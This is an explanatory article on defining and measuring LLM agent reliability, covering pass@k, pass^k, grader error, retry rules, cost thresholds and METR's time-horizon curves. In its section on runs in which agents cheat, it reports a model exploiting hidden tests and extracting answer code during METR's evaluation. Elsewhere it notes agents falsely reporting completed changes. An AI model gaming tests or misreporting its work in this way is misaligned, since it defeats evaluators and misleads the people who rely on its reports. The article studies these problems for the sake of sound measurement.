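# Defining reliable success for LLM agents: success rate, time budget and streaks

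## What a success criterion for a random agent must state

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the usual construction, in which the model runs inside a loop. The loop gives the model instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents, then turns its output into an action, such as a database query, a file edit or a message to a customer. The result of the action becomes part of the model's next input, and the loop repeats until the agent stops. People use such agents for work with a definite outcome, such as fixing a bug in a codebase or moving a flight booking to another day.

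A random agent's outcome can change from one attempt to the next even if the task stays the same. An agent that moves a booking correctly on Monday may cancel it by mistake on Tuesday. The claim that the agent "can do" the task is therefore incomplete without a required success rate, a time limit, and the number of failures allowed along the way.

### Why identical attempts end differently

A language model writes in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token, usually by a pseudo-random draw. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order as its next step, a 20% chance of escalating to a human, a 14% chance of asking a clarifying question and a 2% chance of refusing. The agent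 does something other than look up the order on more than a third of attempts, and everything it reads afterwards is different too. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. Halving it in the toy example raises the chance of a look-up to 87%, and at temperature zero the decoder always picks the most probable token.

Ordinary servers can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which should make attempts identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are nearly tied, the last digits determine which one is chosen. The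 company sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 answers matched, though in a separate speed test such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. The same rounding differences occur when the decoder samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several models and processors, found that they matter for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

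A small change in wording is mostly harmless in a chatbot, but it can decide whether an agent completes its task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults from real projects in which automated tests grade the repair. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the fault. Over the full benchmark, the score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Turning sampling off also lowered one agent's success rate, from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%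 at zero.

Other variation comes from outside the model. Databases change, services time out, and an interface may return half of what the agent requested. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected such faults at a setting meant to affect 15 to 20% of tool calls, and a simple agent's performance fell by 7.5%. The test was small, with 20 tasks and two runs per setting. Users are another source of variation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The shop's database responds the same way each time, but the simulated customer rewords the request in every attempt.

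Only some of this variation is related to correctness. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) removed outside sources of variation by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call, then ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) but filled in the details of the calls less consistently (0.69). Variation in the details had no detectable relation to whether the work was correct, but variation in the order of tools did. Where the order was most stable, 90.2% of attempts were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was least stable. Because two attempts can read differently and both be correct, there is good reason to base a success criterion on verdicts rather than wording.

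### An attempt as a weighted coin

If all that matters is whether an attempt succeeds, each attempt is like tossing a weighted coin. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) formalizes this model. For a given agent, task and grader (the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded), every attempt has the same probability of success, p, which is usually unknown. This probability combines the effects of token sampling, server load and the customer's phrasing.

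This simple model assumes that the evaluator keeps the agent fixed and starts every attempt from the same state. The model version, instructions, tools, surrounding code and budget must all stay the same. If the provider updates the model halfway through a series, the remaining attempts test a different agent. The evaluator must also restore files, databases and memory to their original state before each attempt. If one attempt leaves a booking half-changed, the agent faces a different task on the next.

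Finally, the attempts must be independent, meaning that nothing carries over from one to another. An agent that keeps notes on its earlier failures violates this condition, as does an outage that spoils five attempts in the same hour. Otherwise, the success probabilities multiply, so k attempts all succeed with probability p × p × … × p = p^k. Gupta states the same identity and warns that real runs often deviate from it.

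### Can it, how often, and every time

Everyday speech runs several questions about p together. Whether the agent can ever succeed is the question whether p is above zero. How often it succeeds is p itself. Whether it succeeds every time would, strictly, require p = 1, which no finite number of runs can establish, so in practice people ask about some stated number of attempts k. Evaluators have a measure for each:

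- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is p.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed, so pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, the chance of three failures is 0.3³ = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3%. The chance of three successes is 0.7³ = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%. Both figures describe the same agent on the same task, and the gap between them widens as k grows. At k = 10, the agent is almost certain to succeed at least once but has a 2.8% chance of succeeding every time.

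Current systems show gaps of this kind. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in real software products, Kimi-K3 reached 87.62% on pass@3 and 58.82% on pass^3, and GPT-5.5 reached 82.97% and 57.59%. (Kimi-K3 averaged 73.79% on single attempts, whose cube is only 40%; the pass^3 score is higher because some tasks are much easier than others.) One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts agent tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. For a single task under the coin model, that ratio is p³/p = p², or 0.49 at p = 0.7, so it adds information beyond p only when computed over a set of tasks.

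An evaluator can't observe p directly, and has to estimate the measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Substituting c/n for p in the formulas above gives answers that are wrong on average. With p = 0.7 and ten runs, (c/n)³ averages 38.6% over many repetitions of the experiment, while the true pass^3 is 34.3%. For pass@3, the substitution averages 95.3%, while the true value is 97.3%. This happens because the formulas are curved, so a c above its expected value raises the cube by more than a c equally far below it lowers the cube.

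Counting subsets removes the bias. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Among those choices, C(c,k) consist entirely of successes and C(n−c,k) entirely of failures. The estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Any given set of k runs is all successes with probability p^k, so the expected share of all-success sets is also p^k for any n ≥ k. The same argument works for pass@k, with failures in place of successes. For seven successes in ten runs, the formulas give 35/120, or 29.2%, for pass^3 and 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%, for pass@3. They remove the systematic error, but a single estimate from ten runs can still be noticeably off. The difference between the subset formula and the shortcut shrinks with more runs. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer about a flight-rebooking agent, uses the subset formula for pass@3 and the shortcut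 for pass^3. With its 70 successes in 100 runs, the shortcut gives 34.3% for pass^3 and the subset formula gives 33.9%. For a benchmark, the evaluator computes the estimate for each task and averages the results.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took pass@k from earlier work on program generation by Kulal and colleagues and added an unbiased estimator. Their task was to write short functions that pass a set of unit tests. A programmer with such tests can generate a hundred candidates, run them all and keep one that works, and the failures use little more than computing time. One of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with one candidate and 77.5% with a hundred. Retries help only as far as there is a way to identify a candidate that works, and the 77.5% relied on the tests for this. When the researchers instead chose the candidate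 whose tokens the model was most confident in on average, the success rate was 44.5%.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service agents. A customer who wants to return a water bottle sees only one attempt, and a failed attempt may already have changed the order. The company also needs the agent to treat the next customer with the same request equally well. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. Errors can also accumulate over a long conversation, which is one reason *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends Yao and colleagues' benchmark for measuring consistency.

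The choice of measure can change how developers configure the agent. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied candidates, which raises the chance that at least one of a hundred is correct but makes each one less likely to be correct.

### What the criterion has to specify

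A usable criterion needs six items: the task and its grader, the required success rate, the time budget for each attempt, the length of the streak (successes in a row with no failure between them), the number of attempts allowed, and the confidence level (how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim). An invented agent that moves flight bookings shows what happens when one is missing. Its success probability p is 0.7 when each attempt may last ten minutes and the grader compares the booking database with the correct final state. With an hour per attempt, p rises to 0.85. If the grader only checks the agent's closing message for a confirmation, p is 0.9, because the agent sometimes reports a change it did not make. Unless a row in the table states otherwise, the grader checks the database, attempts last ten minutes and the required rate is 80%.

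| Item left open | A reading that favours the agent | A reading that goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and grader | A confirming message is enough: 90%, passes | The database must match: 70%, fails |
| Required success rate | More than half: 70% passes | At least 80%: 70% fails |
| Budget per attempt | One hour: 85%, passes | Ten minutes: 70%, fails |
| Streak length | One success on the first attempt: 70% chance | Three in a row from the first attempt: 34% chance |
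| Attempts allowed | Ten, to produce three in a row: 86% chance | Three, to produce three in a row: 34% chance |
| Confidence level | None: three successes in three runs count as 100%, passes | 95%: the same three runs rule out only a p below about 37%, so the claim remains unproven |

The last row follows from the coin model, since an agent with p = 0.37 still has a 5% chance of three straight successes. The budget row has a further ambiguity, because "thirty minutes" could mean one long attempt or three ten-minute attempts. The criterion must therefore state whether a limit applies to each attempt or to all of them together.

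Pass@k and pass^k fit the same scheme: pass@k is the chance of a streak of one within k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of a streak of k. Many rules lie between these, and their wording is a poor guide to how strict they are. The booking agent has an 86% chance of getting "three in a row" within ten attempts, and with no limit on attempts any agent whose p is above zero will eventually do it, even though the phrase suggests consistency.

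## Deciding which runs count as successes

The formulas so far start from a verdict on each attempt, and the rule for reaching that verdict can change a reliability figure far more than the choice of formula does. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents twenty times on each of the 507 customer-service and office tasks in their Thinkingbox benchmark. Their grader compares the final database with a correct one. GPT-5.4 passed all twenty attempts on 128 of the tasks, so its pass^20 is 25.2% under the subset formula. The shortcut formula, which they preferred because it separates weak agents better, gives 30.6%, about five points higher.

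The choice of grader can change the success rate much more. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models and found that almost 81% ended with a clean closing message and included at least one action that changed the database. A grader that checked only for those two signs would have passed all of these failures. If it also passed every attempt that deserved to pass, it could have raised the pooled success rate from 34% to 87%.

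### Runs in which the agent cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a hard case for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR tested the model in June to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any public model it had run in the same agent loop.

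The table shows the result under three scoring rules. The last two columns apply these rules to an invented task with ten runs, of which four are honest successes, three are honest failures and three passed by cheating. The pass^3 values come from the subset formula.

| Cheating runs | Sol's 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Invented task: success rate | Invented task: pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 4 of 10, or 40% | 3% |
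| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 4 of 7, or 57% | 11% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | 7 of 10, or 70% | 29% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the success rate estimates how often the agent completes the task within its restrictions. This may understate the agent's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. The estimate also depends on detection, because any cheating that reviewers miss is counted as a success.

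Discarding runs with cheating treats them as missing data, which is harmless only if cheating is unrelated to how an honest attempt would have gone. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs would have failed if attempted honestly, so the remaining runs overstate its success rate. With Sol, discarding runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

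If cheating counts as success, every run with a passing score is a success. This rule is useful for finding out how high the model can score by any means, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do 270 hours' worth of software engineering.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate depended too heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating. The task set also could not support the higher figures, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Even the lowest estimate for Sol has an interval that reaches 40 hours. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and its staff had to approve the post, although METR says it changed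 no conclusions as a result.

Detecting cheating involves judgement. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then several people review them and decide the scores. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Anyone claiming reliability should therefore state the rule for cheating, how many runs it affected, and preferably the result under the other rules. In the invented task, moving from the strictest rule to the most lenient less than doubles the success rate but raises pass^3 almost ninefold.

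### Runs that infrastructure breaks

Some attempts fail through no fault of the agent, such as when a model provider's server stops responding or the machine running the test crashes. Thinkingbox counts API errors and other system errors as failures. However, it repeats a request up to five times if the server returns one of three temporary error codes, so a short interruption doesn't always end the attempt.

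Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, a paper on faster training of agents, used a different rule for their evaluations. They allowed a rerun only when an infrastructure fault had invalidated an attempt, and the rerun had to use the same task, model version and random seed. They kept every retry in the record. If a task remained unavailable, they treated the whole evaluation as incomplete rather than dropping the task from the denominator. Time-outs and the agent's own mistakes and refusals still counted as failures.

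A third option is to remove tasks that do not run properly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scores are based on the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems. An agent that solved all 484 would score 100%, or 96.8% if the other 16 counted as failures.

Counting every fault as a failure measures the reliability of the whole service, which is what matters to a customer whose booking did not change. Replacing invalidated attempts measures the reliability of the agent when everything around it works. This is better for comparing two models, since one provider may have had more faults during testing. Removing tasks also measures the agent alone, but only on the tasks that remain.

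Retries become a problem when the evaluator decides case by case which failures deserve one. The booking agent from the previous section, with p = 0.7, has a 2.8% chance of ten successes in a row. Suppose that the evaluator finds an excuse to rerun half of its failures once. Each place in the streak then has a success probability of

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.805

and the chance of ten in a row rises to 11%. If every failure gets one rerun, the probability per place is 0.91 and the chance of the streak is 39%. At that point the evaluator is really measuring whether the agent succeeds at least once in two tries, ten times over, and reporting it as ten successes in a row.

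Discarding runs because of faults can bias the success rate even when all the faults are real. An evaluator who looks for faults only in failed runs will discard the failures that a fault affected but keep all the successes. The evaluator therefore has to define an invalidating fault before the runs begin and search every log for it, whether the run passed or failed. Some cases will remain arguable, such as a crash that the agent caused by filling the disk.

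### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Even an honest run free of faults may receive a verdict that the user would dispute. In August 2025, METR compared two ways of grading Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions for everything the projects require, including documentation, formatting and new tests. None was good enough to add to the project as it stood, although four had passed the maintainers' tests. METR estimated that submissions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. METR had excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online, so these figures also depend on a discard rule.

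In a larger follow-up from March 2026, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' approval rates by 68%. After the correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and the benchmark's score was on average 24 points above the maintainers' approval rate, compared with 35 points before the correction.

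This is good evidence that passing the tests and being ready to merge are different standards, but weaker evidence about what agents can do. The models had one try and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR also suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a patch to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked patches that had failed the automatic grader and found a valid patch for 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

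### The ceiling set by grader error

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Let f be the chance that it fails a correct run and g the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If the agent's work is truly correct with probability t, the success probability that the evaluator observes is

p = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)g

If a grader wrongly fails a fraction f of correct runs, a perfect agent's recorded success rate is 1 − f. If the grader's errors are independent, the agent's chance of k recorded successes in a row is (1 − f)^k. With f = 1%, the chance of twenty in a row is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and only a more accurate grader can raise it because the agent already makes no mistakes.

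| Correct runs wrongly failed | 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

A perfect agent has at least a 95% chance of twenty successes in a row only if the grader wrongly fails no more than about one correct run in 390. Human reviewers make this error far more often. If the 47 patches in METR's study were all good enough to merge, as the projects' earlier decisions suggest, the maintainers wrongly failed 32% of them. At that rate, a flawless programmer would have a 31% chance of getting three patches approved in a row. Infrastructure faults have the same effect when they count as failures.

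The formula also shows why grading matters more as the required reliability rises. Suppose f = 1% and g = 0. An agent that is correct 50% of the time has a recorded failure rate of 50.5%, and only about 1% of those failures are grading errors. For an agent that is correct 99% of the time, the recorded failure rate is 1.99%, and about half of the failures are grading errors. At 99.9% correct, the share is roughly nine in ten. A measured difference between two highly reliable agents may therefore be mostly grading noise.

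Wrong passes make long streaks look more likely than they are. The grader that reads only the booking agent's closing message records a success rate of 90% instead of 70%. This raises the calculated chance of three successes in a row from 34% to 73%, and of twenty in a row from less than 0.1% to 12%, about 150 times as high. Stricter graders can also pass runs that should fail. On 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that makes the right change but tells the customer something false still passes.

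It also matters whether grading errors fall at random or always hit the same tasks. Suppose one task in a set of 100 has a wrong answer key and the grading is otherwise perfect. If a perfect agent attempts a single task repeatedly, it gets twenty recorded successes in a row on 99 of the tasks and never on the broken one. If each of the twenty attempts is instead on a task drawn at random from the full set, its chance of a full streak is again 82%. Running the broken task more often does not reveal the error, because an agent that could not do the task would also fail twenty times out of twenty, so someone has to read the failed runs and check the key.

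Such checks can remove a large part of a benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' customer-service benchmark. Some of the removed tasks had simple mistakes in the answer key, such as the wrong passenger details. In some cases the key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids, so an agent that followed its instructions would fail. Other tasks were ambiguous, or referred to past dates that made the request impossible. If a correct agent failed all 24 removed tasks, it would score at most 52% on the original set. The real ceiling is probably higher, because an agent's reading of an ambiguous request will sometimes happen to match the key.

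METR says it does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability partly because the estimate would be sensitive to broken tasks. At that level, if one task in a hundred is broken, an agent cannot fail any of the others.

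## Choosing the required success rate

The success rate an agent needs depends on how much harm its failures do, so one way to choose a required rate is to calculate it from that harm. An agent that suggests headlines can be useful even if most of its suggestions are bad, but one that transfers money has to be right nearly every time.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let a success be worth V and an uncaught failure cost L. Each attempt also costs c, whether it succeeds or not. For an agent with success probability p, the average gain from an attempt is

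pV − (1 − p)L − c

An attempt pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c, so the threshold is

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

Suppose V = 100 and c = 5. If failures do no damage (L = 0), the threshold is 5/100, or 5%, so an agent that fails eighteen times out of twenty still produces a net gain. If each uncaught failure causes a loss of 900, the threshold is 905/1,000, or 90.5%. The booking agent with p = 0.7 would gain 65 per attempt on average in the first case and lose 205 in the second.

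A main author of the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, thinks that tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating when reliability is critical and the output is hard to check. With the same V and c, a 98% threshold corresponds to an L of 4,650, so one failure would cancel the value of more than 46 successes.

Review lowers the threshold because a failure that someone catches does no damage. If a reviewer costs m per attempt and catches a share r of failures, the expected damage from a failure falls from L to (1 − r)L, and the cost of an attempt rises from c to c + m. The table applies this to the case where L = 900 and review costs 10 per attempt.

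| Review | Required success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90.5% |
| Catches 90% of failures | 55% |
| Catches 99% of failures | 22% |
| Catches every failure | 15% |

These figures are based on a review cost of 10 and a reviewer who never rejects correct work. The second assumption is optimistic, because maintainers often rejected human patches that their own projects had already accepted. If review costs 60 instead of 10, even a perfect reviewer only lowers the threshold to 65%.

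So far, the alternative to using the agent has been leaving the task undone. If a person could do it reliably for 60, that option has a net value of 40, so the agent's expected net value must exceed 40 instead of zero. Without review, this raises the required success rate to 45% if failures are harmless and 94.5% if each one costs 900. The agent can also try first, with the person doing the task only if a reviewer catches a failure. If the review is perfect and costs 10, each attempt costs 15 including the review and saves 60 when it succeeds, so trying the agent first is worthwhile above a success rate of 15/60, or 25%.

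OpenAI's own use of agents fits this pattern. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, cites company figures showing that coding agents assisting its researchers completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The median researcher nevertheless used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Researchers can inspect the results and discard the bad ones, so a success rate below one half can be good enough.

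The rate also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for running them. All four rates fall between the 5% and 90.5% thresholds in the example above. OpenAI warns that the improvement since March may partly reflect changes in which tasks its staff give to agents.

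METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", which compares costs directly and doesn't require choosing a success rate. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is the budget at which a human and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each one-percent speedup. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure suits work with a continuous score, such as speed, but tasks that either succeed or fail, such as changing a customer's booking, still need a success rate.

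### Why a low rate can matter for dangerous capabilities

An attacker trying to break into a computer system may need only one success. If failed attempts cost little and do the attacker no harm, L is close to zero and the threshold is c/V. At $50 per attempt and a prize of $100,000, the threshold is 0.05%. An agent with a 5% chance of success needs 20 attempts on average, at a cost of $1,000, and has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. Pass@k is the right measure for this attacker, so an evaluator would be wrong to dismiss the capability because the agent fails 95% of the time.

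The argument depends on the attacker being able to keep trying. Suppose that each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding becomes

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.1)] = 0.05 / 0.145

or about 34%. An evaluation of a dangerous capability therefore has to state how many attempts an attacker could plausibly make and whether failures would stop the attack, as well as the success rate.

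AI companies publish safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, levels of a dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

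Anthropic defines one of its thresholds by the effect of its AI on research, which must speed up enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

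An agent could cross such a threshold with a modest success rate, because researchers can run many attempts and keep the ones that work. OpenAI placed a model at High for self-improvement in the same autumn that its agents were still failing more than half of the longer research tasks. A threshold defined by its effect is closer to the actual concern than a test pass rate, but harder to check. METR's range extends well above and below Anthropic's line, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report.

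### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon ties a success rate to a length of task. METR calculates it in four steps.

METR first works out how long each task takes a human. Its suite contains about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The horizon is therefore measured in human working time, and an agent often finishes the same work several times faster.

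Next, METR starts six independent runs of the agent on each task and records whether each run passes or fails. (A METR analysis from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number.)

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time t, METR models the success probability as

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

When t = h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family does not dominate.

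The last step is to solve the equation for t. Rearranging gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, so the horizon at success rate p is

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8, the bracket equals 1/4, and the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provides a worked example. On the original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The slope follows from these two numbers:

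27/289 = (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

With this slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only 1.5. Raising the success rate from 50% (even odds) to 80% (four to one) takes about three and a half halvings. Reaching 99% (99 to one) takes more than eleven, which shortens the task to about 7 seconds.

### Two very different answers at 99%

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by the time a human would need. One reason to expect this is that longer tasks have more steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If T is the half-life, the agent completes a task of length t with probability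 2^(−t/T), and its horizon at success rate p is T × log₂(1/p).

The table compares the two curves for Opus 4.5, both starting from the same 50% horizon. In the logistic column, the values below the 80% row are extrapolations.

| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 2 min | 21 min |
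| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 0.13 seconds | 25 seconds |

The task lengths on the two curves differ by a factor of about 3.4 at 80%, 37 at 99% and nearly 200 at 99.9%. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires a task about one tenth as long under Ord's model, but about one fiftieth as long under the logistic curve with this slope. An estimate of task length at 50% success is therefore very little help in predicting the length at 99% unless there is independent evidence for the shape of the curve.

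The 27-minute figure is well below the 93 minutes that Ord's model predicts, but this gap may be weak evidence against the model. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so results on very short or very long tasks can move both figures.

METR demonstrated this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by changing the data so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. In the log-likelihood, which METR maximizes to fit the curve, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as a failure on one with a predicted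 rate of 50%.

Two further problems make the slope look too shallow. Until March 2026, METR's calculation unintentionally penalized steep slopes, which affected the published figures for Opus 4.5. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks labeled as short are actually long, and failures on these lower the apparent success rate on short tasks. METR thinks that correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but it can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

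A small change in slope has a large effect on the 99% horizon. If β for Opus 4.5 were 0.65 instead of 0.58, its 99% horizon would be 15 seconds instead of 7. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each model, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate any one model's slope reliably.

Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment after surviving so far. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's newer view that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". He changed his view after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which generalize Ord's model by adding a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading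 models. With the half-life of Opus 4.5, these shapes would put the 99% horizon between 15 seconds and 2.6 minutes.

Zhao argues that a horizon curve cannot show whether the hazard really declines within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The overall success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The agent appears to fail often in the first hour of work and rarely in the second, although the hazard is constant within every task. This is because the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks by one hour, and most of the remaining successes are on easy ones.

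For someone who needs a 99% success rate, even short jobs are risky if failures cluster early in every task. If the agent instead fails mostly on certain kinds of task, the user may be able to identify and avoid those, and the agent's success rate could be high on much longer tasks of other kinds. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish between the two explanations. In Zhao's analysis of METR's runs, the data did not clearly support a falling hazard for any model, although this result relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

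### Whether METR should demand more than 50%

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The whole current suite has about 230. To show a success rate above 99% with 95% confidence, an agent would have to pass roughly 300 independent runs without a failure. The tasks would have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the problems that make the agent fail in real use. They would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times.

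Broken tasks are another obstacle because they cap every agent's score. Agents may also fail occasionally on trivial tasks. One of the alternative curves METR tried allows for this by multiplying the logistic prediction by 0.995. That curve never reaches 99.9%, so under it the agent has no 99.9% horizon.

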